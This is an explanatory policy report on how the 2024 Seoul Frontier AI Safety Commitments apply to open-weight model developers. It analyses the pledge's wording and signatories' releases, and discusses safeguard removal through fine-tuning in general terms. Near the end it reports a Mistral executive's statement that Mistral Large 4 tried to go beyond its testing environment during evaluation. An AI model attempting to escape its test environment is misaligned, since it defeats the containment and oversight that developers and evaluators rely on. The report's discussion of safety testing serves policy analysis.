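# Open-weight developers and the 2024 Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

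## What was agreed at Seoul in 2024, and what is an open-weight model?

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or the Seoul pledge, are voluntary promises that AI companies made to the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea. Sixteen companies agreed to them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, and four more had joined by 7 February 2025. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most advanced models. Each also promised to hold back any model whose severe risks it could not reduce to a tolerable level.

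Several signatories, including Meta in the United States and Mistral AI in France, let the public download models they have trained. Once someone has downloaded a model, the company can no longer withhold it. Other developers of strong downloadable models, such as the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, never signed, so the pledge does not apply to them.

### Weights, and what changes when a company publishes them

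A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. The developer sets the weights by training the model, which means running it on many examples and adjusting the weights until the outputs come close to what the developer wants. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the finished weights costs almost nothing, and anyone who has them can run the model.

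Most people use a model without having its weights. They type into a website, or their software sends requests through an API (application programming interface), and the company's servers send back an answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment with guidance from over 100 experts, places this arrangement in the middle of a range. The range starts with models that no outsider can use, followed by models inside a single application, models open to requests through an API, and models that customers may also adapt through the API while the weights stay with the company. An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. People often call such models "open source", but the term is usually inaccurate because the developer withholds the training code and data and may attach a restrictive licence, as Meta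 does with Llama.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which studied open weights in 2024 under a presidential order, identified three consequences of publishing them. First, whoever holds the weights can alter the model. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but this behavior is stored in the weights, so further training on harmful examples can undo it. A user can also leave out the separate filters that a company would run on its own servers to screen requests and answers. Altering a model in these ways takes far less skill and computing power than training one from scratch. This ease of alteration is also the main attraction of open weights for honest users, who can adapt a model to a minority language or to drafting legal documents without the budget of a large company.

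The developer of an open-weight model also cannot take it back. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete their copies, which deters casual misusers, but anyone who has already downloaded the weights can pass them on. Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model in December 2023 through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central point at which anyone could stop the distribution. A company that runs a model on its own servers can fix a fault for every user at once, whereas an open-weight developer can only publish a better version and hope that people switch.

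The developer can also no longer see what people do with the model. Users who run it on their own machines need not share their data with anyone, which matters a good deal to hospitals and banks, but the developer then cannot notice a user planning a cyberattack and close the account. The NTIA noted, however, that very large models usually need rented data centres, whose operators retain some ability to act on takedown requests.

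Closed models can also be misused. Users get past their safeguards with cleverly worded prompts, and attackers still succeed at a high rate, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But the company running a closed model can still see these attempts and respond. Open-weight developers do have some defences. The same report cites research finding that leaving harmful material out of the training data resists later tampering about ten times better than defences added afterwards, though it may also remove some useful abilities. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI deliberately retrained them for harm and reported that the altered versions stayed below its threshold for high capability. OpenAI was testing its own product, and researchers still find it hard to judge how well such measures will hold up against determined attackers.

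### From Bletchley Park to Seoul

The pledge came out of a series of international summits that began in Britain. In May 2023 the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI met the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and argued that the UK could lead a summit on governing AI. Sunak announced one the following month. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, hawks in the Conservative Party did not want China at the summit, while Sunak's team thought an agreement without China would mean far less. China was invited and attended.

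The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to the UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They declared that those who develop unusually powerful and potentially harmful AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety. The declaration put no specific duty on any company.

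Before the event, six companies (Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta) published outlines of their safety policies, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. On the second day, the leaders of nine companies, counting Google and Google DeepMind as one, agreed with a smaller group of governments to collaborate on testing new models. The participants listed in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) include Meta and Mistral AI, which released Mixtral a month later, but not China or any Chinese company.

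Under this first voluntary arrangement, four major developers agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to give the UK's new AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

South Korea and the UK jointly hosted the next summit, on 21 and 22 May 2024. President Yoon Suk Yeol and Sunak chaired a video meeting of leaders on the first day, and the two governments announced the companies' pledge. Ritchie and colleagues note that it was modelled on the safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. Developers that released their models openly also signed, including Meta and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. In statements accompanying the UK government's *Historic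 first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Nick Clegg of Meta described the company's Llama 3 as a state-of-the-art open source model, and Najwa Aaraj, who headed the institute, said it was committed to open-sourcing its language models.

On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU took up the same idea, agreeing to develop shared thresholds for severe risk, such as the point at which a model could meaningfully help someone obtain a chemical or biological weapon. China attended in person but is not among the signatories listed in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, although Zhipu AI, the one Chinese company in the first group, had joined the companies' pledge.

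The British government has added signatories to the list on its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), once, on 7 February 2025, and had not changed the list again as of June 2026. MLex (2025), a news service on regulation, named the new signatories that day as Magic, MiniMax, 01.AI and NVIDIA. METR, a research organisation that tracks company safety policies, lists the same twenty signatories as the government page.

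| Home country | Agreed 21 May 2024 | Added to the list 7 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, NVIDIA |
| China | Zhipu AI | MiniMax, 01.AI |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | Mistral AI | |

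The additions raised the number of Chinese signatories from one to three. Alibaba, which had invested in both Zhipu AI and MiniMax, did not itself sign.

### What the signatories promised

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has eight numbered commitments under three headings, which the signatories call outcomes. The copy cited here is from AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents.

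Outcome 1, which takes up most of the text, covers risk management. The companies promise to assess the risks of their models before release and, as appropriate, before and during training. They also promise to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company had adequately reduced it, and to explain how they chose them. They will describe the measures that will keep risks below the thresholds and the steps they will take if a model reaches one. If no measure is enough, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

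Under Outcome 2 the companies promise to hold themselves accountable for this internally by assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources. Under Outcome 3 they agree to publish how they are carrying out the commitments, except where publication would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. They also agree to share fuller details with trusted parties such as their home governments.

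Besides the eight commitments, the signatories affirmed a list of existing good practices. These include red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and protecting unreleased model weights from theft. All the promises apply only to frontier AI, which the signatories define as general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.

The one item with a deadline was for each company to show how it had met the commitments by publishing its safety framework in time for the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The four newcomers joined three days before the summit opened. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows that several of the original sixteen also missed the deadline.

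### A voluntary promise among competitors

The text of the commitments describes them as voluntary and includes no penalty or provision for an inspector. Each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether its models have reached them. For outside scrutiny, a company need only explain how, "if at all", governments, academics or the public take part in assessing its adherence.

Several people who welcomed the pledge said at the time that it would not be enough. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the international report on AI safety, wrote in the UK government's announcement that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it. Dan Hendrycks, then safety adviser to xAI, saw it as groundwork for national laws. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit that Hendrycks directed, titled its newsletter item on Seoul *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient*.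 Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, was more hopeful. He expected the pledge to speed up shared standards and help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. On that view, public scrutiny can partly substitute for a regulator, though only where a company has published a framework specific enough for outsiders to check.

The British government had not yet replaced the pledge with law when Ritchie and colleagues wrote in 2025, although the Labour Party had won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models.

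The pledge has no enforcement, so it is open to free-riding, which means benefiting from what others provide without contributing. For example, if two of three flatmates always clean the kitchen, the third can cook in a clean kitchen without ever cleaning it.

Restraint by AI developers works in much the same way. A company that delays a model to make it safer, or withholds it altogether, is the only one to lose customers and time, while everyone, including its competitors, benefits from the misuse it prevents. A developer that hasn't signed the pledge can therefore enjoy the added safety and also gain those customers. A signatory can free-ride too, by taking credit for signing and then setting thresholds so high, or writing a framework so vague, that it never has to give anything up. But developers also have reputations, legal liabilities and corporate customers to consider, which give each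 of them some reason to be careful whatever the others do.

Open weights make the problem harder because a single release is enough. If one company withholds a model that is good at writing malicious software and a competitor publishes the weights of an equally capable one, attackers in every country have what they need. For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats managing the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest. The competitor can argue that its release adds little danger if similar models are already available. Policy specialists call this added danger marginal risk, and the NTIA recommended it as the measure for policy on open weights. But the NTIA also warned that the existence of other unsafe models does not make it wise to release one more, and a series of releases that each add a little danger can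 together add a great deal.

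## What does the pledge ask of a company that publishes weights?

The Seoul commitments never mention open-weight models. In the UK government's published text, the word "weights" occurs twice, each time in the phrase "unreleased model weights". An open-weight developer therefore has to infer its duties from general promises about developing and deploying frontier AI. How much it has promised to do depends largely on what "deploy" and "frontier AI" mean.

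### Is publishing weights a way of deploying a model?

The signatories define "frontier AI" and "home governments", but not "deploy". A company could argue that it deploys a model only when it runs the model for users, and that anyone who downloads the weights and installs them on a server is the deployer. Open-weight developers sometimes use the word this way. In his statement for the UK government's announcement, Nick Clegg of Meta described safety tools that help developers who use Meta's models "deploy them safely".

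The rest of the wording makes this argument hard to defend. Outcome 1 is about managing risks "when developing and deploying" models, and the signatories name no third activity. If publishing weights fell outside both, a company would have to assess a model before letting customers send it questions, but not before giving everyone the same model in a form they can alter. The signatories also say that risk assessments should consider "foreseeable use and misuse", and most use of an open-weight model happens on other people's machines.

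The UK government, one of the two governments behind the pledge, was already using "deployment" to include the release of weights seven months before Seoul. Its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide to what companies might put in their safety policies, gave "open-sourcing of models" as its example of "irreversible deployment". The guide also treated the choice between an API and open-sourcing as a choice about how to deploy, and it defined frontier AI in almost the same words as the pledge. *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, describes Commitment IV as requiring companies to restrict "public deployment" until they have effective safeguards. Offering weights for download is among the most public forms of deployment.

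Lawmakers have been more explicit. Under California's 2025 law on frontier AI (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification or copying. Recital 97 of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists "direct download" among the ways of placing a model on the market, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* lists downloads alongside APIs. None of this binds the Seoul signatories, but it supports the ordinary reading that a company deploys a model when it publishes the weights.

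### What commitments I to IV require

The assessment before deployment is the only one in Commitment I not qualified by "as appropriate". An open-weight developer can't withdraw a model if a later test goes badly, so this is also the last assessment that can affect that model.

The signatories also say their assessments should consider how well mitigations work against foreseeable misuse, which for a published model plainly includes users removing its safeguards. The UK government's guide gives a model "modified to remove safeguards after open-sourcing" as an example of the unexpected use that companies should plan for. A developer that tests only the finished model, which refuses dangerous requests, has measured a defence that a hostile user can remove. The guide recommends giving outside evaluators a version without safety mitigations and letting them fine-tune it (train it further), because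 otherwise they can't fully judge the risks of wide distribution. The Seoul signatories say only that assessments "should consider" outside evaluations "as appropriate".

Under Commitment II, a company can define its thresholds by a model's capabilities, by estimates of risk, by the safeguards in place or by the context of deployment. This choice can determine whether an open-weight model crosses a threshold. Suppose two companies have equally capable models that can help write malicious software. One sells access through a monitored API and the other publishes the weights. If both companies use a threshold based on capability alone, both models cross it. If they use one based on risk, the closed model may stay below it because its developer can spot and ban abusers, while the published model crosses it. The second company could also count only marginal risk, meaning the risk its model adds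 to what attackers can already download, and conclude that it is far below the threshold.

The signatories accept some limits on this freedom. They should explain their thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and make it possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. They should also take advice from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate". The British guide had set a higher standard, recommending thresholds specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them.

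Commitment III covers mitigations, such as changing how the system behaves and securing unreleased weights. Neither helps much after publication, because users can undo the changes in behavior and the weights are no longer secret. Weight security is nonetheless central to existing safety frameworks. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), developers commit to protecting the weights of their more dangerous models against increasingly sophisticated thieves. Under the pledge, a company might therefore spend months protecting a model's weights from theft and then publish them.

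The duty to secure "unreleased" weights ends at publication because nobody can secure a public file, but that wording doesn't give a company permission to publish. Whether it may do so depends on Commitment IV, under which signatories continue to develop and deploy a model "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". Residual risk is what remains after mitigation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the usual practice, in which a company tests a model's capabilities before adding safeguards and then analyses the remaining risk, often using red-teaming.

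A company running a closed model can repeat that analysis every month and tighten its safeguards if the answer changes. An open-weight developer has to make one judgment that holds for as long as copies circulate, even though people may later combine those copies with better tools or other models. Signatories also promise in Commitment V to identify further mitigations when risks call for them, but an open-weight developer can do so only for its next model. A published model therefore needs a wider margin of safety on release day than a closed one. The British guide similarly recommends conservative thresholds and small-scale or reversible deployment before anything irreversible.

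If a company can't keep a model's risk below its threshold, the pledge commits it not to develop or deploy the model. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls this a strong pre-commitment that puts preventing emergencies ahead of commercial pressure. But its strength depends on the threshold the company sets and on the company's own assessment of the risk. If the danger comes from publishing the weights, the company can keep them private and offer the model through a monitored API, provided that this brings the risk below the threshold.

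Signatories can also change their approaches, which they say "may evolve" with the science, and they promise to publish updates that give their reasons. The commitments set no notice period and don't require an update to come before a release, so a company could raise its cyber threshold on the day it publishes a model that would have crossed the old one. Others could still criticize its reasons. California's law similarly gives a large developer 30 days after a material change to publish the new framework and a justification, but it adds civil penalties for violations.

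### A developer that trails the best models

All these duties apply only to frontier AI, which must "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A developer whose best model is somewhat weaker than the leading ones can argue that it has no frontier model, and therefore nothing to assess or withhold under the pledge. Many open-weight developers are in roughly this position, though how far they trail depends on the measure.

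The definition also leaves the date of comparison unclear. The British guide referred to "today's most advanced models", but the signatories left out "today's". A good open-weight model released in 2026 easily qualifies if it is compared with the models of May 2024, when the first sixteen companies agreed to the pledge. But "frontier" more naturally implies a comparison that moves as the leaders improve, in which case the models of a developer that always stays a few months behind never qualify. The definition also doesn't specify whether a model must match the leaders in everything or only in the skill that makes it dangerous, or whether models that companies keep for internal use count among "the most advanced".

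A strict reader has one good argument against the loophole. The signatories varied widely in size, and several probably had no model equal to the best when they signed, yet all of them promised to publish a framework. It would be strange for a company to promise thresholds and mitigations for models it did not have and might never have. A lenient reader can reply that these companies were promising what they would do if they caught up.

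The definition was narrow because the UK government wanted to avoid burdening small firms, and it said that processes such as setting risk thresholds in advance were not designed for less capable systems. But a model doesn't become less dangerous when a rival releases a better one. If a leading model crosses a threshold for cyberattacks in January, a weaker developer's model that reaches the same level in May can do the same damage. It may do more if the developer publishes the weights, since the January model might be available only through monitored accounts.

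California avoids part of this problem by using a fixed threshold of 10^26 computing operations in training, which doesn't rise automatically when competitors improve. Even so, its legislators warned that models behind the frontier might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and need further legislation.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, uses a comparison better suited to open weights than the Seoul definition's. Signatories need not apply the code's security measures to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights the public can download. The developer of the strongest downloadable model therefore gets no exemption, even if closed models are far more capable. Under the Seoul definition, that developer may have the best case for being exempt, even though its release would add the most to what attackers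 can obtain.

### A worked example

Suppose that a signatory wants to publish the weights of a model with strong cyber skills. Its safety framework sets a threshold for models that would let someone with little training break into an ordinary company's network. In tests, the model refuses almost every request for help with such an attack, but after some inexpensive further training it stops refusing and crosses the threshold. The best closed models reached the same level four months earlier, and their developers offer them only through monitored accounts. No model with these skills is available for download.

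On a strict reading, the pledge applies because the model matches the most advanced ones in the relevant skill, even if it is worse at mathematics or translation. The company must assess the model with its safeguards removed, because removing them is foreseeable misuse. Without them the model crosses the threshold, so the company has to find a mitigation that still works once the weights are public. It could retrain the model without the most harmful material and test it again. If that fails, the company can't publish the weights, though it could still sell access through an API if monitoring keeps the risk below the threshold. A competitor's stronger model makes no difference unless the company's threshold accounts for what is already available.

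On a lenient reading, a model four months behind the most advanced models doesn't match them, so it isn't frontier AI and the company may publish it without breaking the pledge. Even if the company accepted that the pledge applied, it could test the model only in the form it plans to release, with refusals intact, and report that it stays below the threshold. It could add that the release changes little because other companies already offer comparable capabilities. Or it could revise its threshold and explain why.

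The lenient arguments differ in strength. Testing only the model that refuses is hard to reconcile with the duty to consider misuse. The argument about what is already available is weak when no comparable weights are public, because an attacker can run downloaded weights in private, while a model behind an account can be monitored. The argument from the definition is much stronger, because a company that trails by four months can fairly say that its model does not "match" the best. A strict reader has to answer by comparing the models skill by skill, which the wording permits but does not require. The company could therefore accept that its model is dangerous, publish it anyway and deny breaking the pledge.

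### What is missing, and what the 2023 commitments had

The example would have been easier to settle if the pledge had included a rule on how publishing weights affects an assessment, a common threshold, a penalty and a condition on who must join. Computer Weekly asked the British technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

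The Seoul commitments apply to each signatory whether or not its competitors make the same promises, unlike some treaties, which bind their members only once enough parties have signed. They also have no clause releasing a company from its promise if a rival publishes an equally dangerous model, so a company that wants this exception would have to write it into its own framework.

The phrase about unreleased weights comes from commitments that seven companies made to the US government in July 2023. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they promised to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, limiting staff access and storing them securely to reduce the risk of "unsanctioned release". The Seoul signatories repeated the main promise almost word for word. Eight more companies, including Cohere, IBM and Nvidia, joined the White House commitments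 in September 2023. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they agreed it was vital that weights be released "only when intended and when security risks are considered".

That sentence deals with deliberate release more directly than anything in the Seoul text, but a company can satisfy it by considering the risks and then publishing anyway. The July promises about particular models also covered only those more powerful overall than anything then released, while the Seoul commitments also cover models that match the best. In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) noted that the July commitments lacked any review before deployment tied to the results of risk assessments, a gap that Commitment IV fills. The *International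 AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study that found companies had kept the July promises unevenly and had done worst at securing weights.

### Was the vagueness worth it?

The best defence of the loose wording is that a rule against publishing powerful weights would probably have driven away some signatories. Meta and the Technology Innovation Institute agreed to the same text as OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to their leading models. Even the British guide, which warned that nobody can recall an open-sourced model, said that the benefits to researchers might in some cases outweigh the risks. Unlike a ban, a general promise about risk also lets a company publish weights if it finds safeguards that last.

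Tests for dangerous capabilities were also immature in 2024, so precise rules might soon have become outdated. Anna Makanju of OpenAI welcomed the emphasis on refining approaches as the science developed, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at the University of Toronto, praised the flexibility to adapt as the technology changed.

Companies with opposite policies can all claim to comply, which makes it hard for outsiders to show that one of them hasn't. Beth Barnes, the head of METR, said at the time that international agreement on "red lines" was vital, and she was pleased that so many parties had agreed to set them. But the twenty companies agreed to draw their own lines without agreeing on where those lines should be. Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, said that thresholds needed to be interoperable, so that companies protected one another as well as themselves.

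The need to keep open-weight developers in the agreement explains why the pledge doesn't ban open release, but not why it leaves the subject out. Seven months earlier, the British government had published suitable language on irreversible deployment and the removal of safeguards. The signatories could have promised to test each model without its safeguards before publishing it, and to report the result. That would have required more of Meta and Mistral AI, but they could still have released open models.

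## Which signatories publish the weights of their models?

Sixteen of the twenty signatories have let the public download the weights of at least one general-purpose model. The exceptions are Anthropic, Inflection AI, Magic and Samsung Electronics. Some of the sixteen publish their best model, while others keep it for paying customers and publish something weaker. Publishing only weaker models gives attackers less capable models to misuse. It also makes it easier for a company to argue that its releases aren't frontier AI and so fall outside the commitments.

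The table lists companies from most to least open and describes their positions in early December 2026, unless an entry gives another date. A company whose listed release dates from 2025 or earlier may well have published other weights since.

| Signatory | Country | Joined | Recent open-weight release | Is its strongest model open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI | France | May 2024 | Mistral Large 4, 29 October 2026 | Yes |
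| Amazon | United States | May 2024 | Ergo, 1 December 2026 | Apparently yes |
| Zhipu AI | China | May 2024 | GLM-5.3, 2026 | Strongest or close to it; GLM-5.4 followed |
| NVIDIA | United States | February 2025 | Nemotron 3 Ultra, 2026 | Apparently yes |
| IBM | United States | May 2024 | Granite 4.0, October 2025 | Yes, in 2025 |
| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | May 2024 | Falcon-H1, May 2025 | Yes, in 2025 |
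| Cohere | Canada | May 2024 | Command A Reasoning, August 2025 | Yes, in 2025, for non-commercial use |
| G42 | United Arab Emirates | May 2024 | K2 Think, September 2025, with a university | Its joint models were, in 2025 |
| MiniMax | China | February 2025 | M2.5, February 2026 | Not yet; M4 weights promised |
| Meta | United States | May 2024 | Muse Spark Open, 15 October 2026 | No |
| Google | United States | May 2024 | Gemma 4, April 2026 | No |
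| OpenAI | United States | May 2024 | gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, August 2025 | No |
| xAI | United States | May 2024 | Grok 2.5, August 2025 | No |
| Microsoft | United States | May 2024 | Phi-4-reasoning, April 2025 | No |
| Naver | South Korea | May 2024 | HyperCLOVA X SEED, April 2025 | No, in 2025 |
| 01.AI | China | February 2025 | Yi-1.5, May 2024 | No, from October 2024 |
| Anthropic | United States | May 2024 | None | No |
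| Inflection AI | United States | May 2024 | None | No |
| Magic | United States | February 2025 | None | No |
| Samsung Electronics | South Korea | May 2024 | None comparable | No |

Some of these companies' release practices differ from what their reputations suggest. Cohere sells AI to businesses, but anyone could download its best models of 2025 under a licence that forbids commercial use. IBM publishes its Granite models under Apache 2.0, a licence with very few conditions, although they are small and much less capable than the leading models. 01.AI became known for its open Yi models, but when it joined the pledge, it had been offering a stronger model, Yi-Lightning, only as a paid service for four months.

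G42's entry is unusual because the company and its partner, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, built K2 Think by further training a Qwen model from Alibaba, which has not signed the commitments.

Google, Microsoft and Naver design small models for publication while selling larger ones. xAI instead published an old flagship, Grok 2.5, about a month after it launched Grok 4. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models were its first open-weight releases in more than five years, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's AI Models To Be Available On Amazon's AWS For First Time*. They came seven months after DeepSeek released R1, a downloadable model that attracted a lot of attention. OpenAI's product lead, Dmitry Pimenov, explained the release in Amazon's *OpenAI open weight models available today on AWS* by saying that such models help developers of every size build and innovate.

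### How close the published models are to the best

Whether the pledge covers a release depends on how the model compares with the most advanced models. Amazon (2026) introduced Ergo with a comparison that includes open-weight models from five signatories and closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The scores below are the percentage of tasks each model solved on the first attempt. DeepSWE is a public test of software engineering, AI SWE is a private one with tasks from Amazon's own businesses, and Terminal-Bench Science covers scientific work.

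| Model | Weights | DeepSWE | AI SWE | Terminal-Bench Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ergo (Amazon) | Open | 74.2 | 65.4 | 21.3 |
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu AI) | Open | 69.5 | 44.3 | 5.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Open | 59.1 | 39.4 | 3.1 |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | Open | 56.6 | 28.1 | 1.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (NVIDIA) | Open | 3.7 | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Closed | 71.3 | 85.3 | 61.2 |
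| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Closed | 71.2 | 80.8 | 67.9 |

Amazon ran most of these tests itself while launching a competing product, so small differences deserve little weight, though large ones are more informative. On DeepSWE, Ergo scored slightly higher than either closed model, and GLM-5.3 was within two points of them. On Terminal-Bench Science, GPT-6 Astra solved more than three times as many tasks as Ergo and about twelve times as many as GLM-5.3.

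Amazon could therefore say that Ergo matches the most advanced models or that it clearly doesn't, depending on the test. None of the three tests measures how much a model would help someone attack a network or make a weapon, which a company would need to know before publishing it.

### Meta's move from Llama to Muse

Meta has changed its practice more than any other signatory. When it signed in May 2024, it was the best-known American publisher of open weights, and Nick Clegg called "democratizing access" to the technology essential to innovation in a statement for the UK government. In July 2024, Meta released new Llama models, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained the policy in an open letter. He argued that researchers and regulators can examine open tools more easily than closed ones, and that open release keeps power from concentrating in a few companies, according to NZ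 Herald's *Meta releases open source AI model*.

Zuckerberg also had a business reason. Meta reaches its customers largely through phones whose makers set the rules, and he complained about Apple's fees and restrictions on app developers. He didn't want to depend on another company's AI in the same way. The NZ Herald article added that Meta had less to lose by giving models away because, unlike Microsoft and Google, it had no large cloud business through which to sell AI. If other firms built on Llama, Meta would gain the sort of influence that Google has through Android. By then, according to a Meta vice-president, people had downloaded Llama models 300 million times.

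Meta was still publishing weights in April 2025, when it released the first Llama 4 models. On 30 July 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in a public letter that "personal superintelligence", his term for highly capable AI that serves individuals, would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He did not say which capabilities would lead Meta to withhold a model's weights.

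Muse Spark, the first model from the laboratory Meta had set up that summer, was closed. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), published on 8 April, presented it as the first product of a "ground-up overhaul" of the company's AI work. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) described it as a clean break from Llama, which had done only moderately well with users and in independent rankings. But Zuckerberg said the same day that the Muse family would include new open source models.

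Four months later, in August 2026, Meta returned to open weights with the release of Muse Glimmer, a smaller model. It also promised to publish the weights of the stronger Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). In an accompanying essay, Zuckerberg set Meta apart from OpenAI and Anthropic, which had lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation (training one model on the answers of another).

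The promise did not extend to Meta's newest models. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 2 September that Meta had released Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it would open the weights. On 12 October the company announced two closed models, Wonder and Wonder Full, which it claimed could rival the most advanced versions of ChatGPT and Claude. Three days later it released the weights of Muse Spark Open with the announcement *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026). The file name of the announcement's artwork contains the number 1.2, so this is probably the model that Zuckerberg had promised in August. It appeared about nine weeks after the promise, when Meta was already selling stronger models.

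Since the 2026 releases, Meta, much like Google, has charged customers for its strongest models and let anyone download a weaker one. Muse Spark Open is still a large model, with 816 billion parameters (another word for weights), of which 42 billion are active at a time. Meta says it can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers, so a determined person could use it without a data centre or a company monitoring its use.

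### Did the pledge influence Meta?

Meta has publicly cited competition, customers, concentrated power and, in Zuckerberg's July 2025 letter, safety as reasons for opening and closing its models. Neither that letter nor the accounts of the Muse launches give the Seoul pledge as a reason for keeping a model closed.

There is some evidence that the Seoul commitments indirectly influenced Meta's release of an open-weight model. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because other people can modify an open-weight model, and it said the model had passed release criteria drawn from its Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026). The signatories promised at Seoul to check models against a written framework before release. Meta might have adopted such a check anyway, since it also faces European law and possible lawsuits.

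Competition explains the timing of Meta's closed release better than safety does. AFP's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026) reported that Llama had lagged behind the rest of the industry and that Zuckerberg was pushing the company to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic. Those companies charge for access, and a firm spending heavily on a comparable model has an obvious reason to do the same. Meta also promised open models on the day it launched the closed one, which suggests it hadn't concluded that open release was too dangerous in general.

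A defender of Meta could argue that a company may keep its newest model closed both to earn money and because it doesn't yet know what the model can do, then publish the weights after learning more from customers' use. Meta offered Muse Spark as a service for six months before publishing the weights of a version of it. But if safety was a large part of the decision, Meta could have shown this by naming a test result or capability that led it to hold back a particular model.

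### Mistral Large 4 and MiniMax M4

Mistral AI has kept closer to its original practice, with some exceptions. In May 2025 it offered Mistral Medium 3 only as a service. It then published Mistral Large 3, which Mistral AI's *Mistral 3* described as its most capable model to date, under Apache 2.0. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (16 March 2026) announced another model under the same licence. According to heise's *Mistral AI*, the company switched to a modified MIT licence for Medium 3.5 but still let anyone download the weights.

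On 6 October 2026 Mistral released a preview of its largest model, Mistral Large 4 (nicknamed "Le Chonk"), on its API. Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models* gave 27 October as the public release date. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reported that the weights came out on 29 October and that Mistral had promised them by the end of the month. The model has about a trillion parameters, and the examples in its documentation use eight graphics processors, so few people will run it at home, but a company or a criminal group could run it on a rented server.

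The licence for Large 4 lets users train the model further and use it commercially, but anyone who wants to sell access to it needs a separate agreement with Mistral. That requirement protects Mistral's income but does little for safety, because someone planning a cyberattack is unlikely to be deterred by licence terms.

Mistral took some care over cyber risks. It planned to give security experts and government authorities a less restricted version before the public release, which is close to what the British government had recommended in 2023. Mistral acknowledged that the model could make real attacks easier and said it had adjusted the safeguards accordingly. It also reported that the model refused 96.6 per cent of malicious cyber requests, the highest rate it had measured among open models. Mistral measured this rate itself, with the model's refusals intact, so the tests on the less restricted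 version matter more. Its vice-president of science, Pierre Stock, told Reuters that the model had tried to go beyond its testing environment but that the company had expected this and prevented it.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, dismissed American executives' warnings of an existential threat from AI as self-serving. Mistral had agreed in 2024 to withhold models with intolerable risks, but the two positions are compatible because a firm can accept that a model might help hackers and still doubt that AI threatens humanity.

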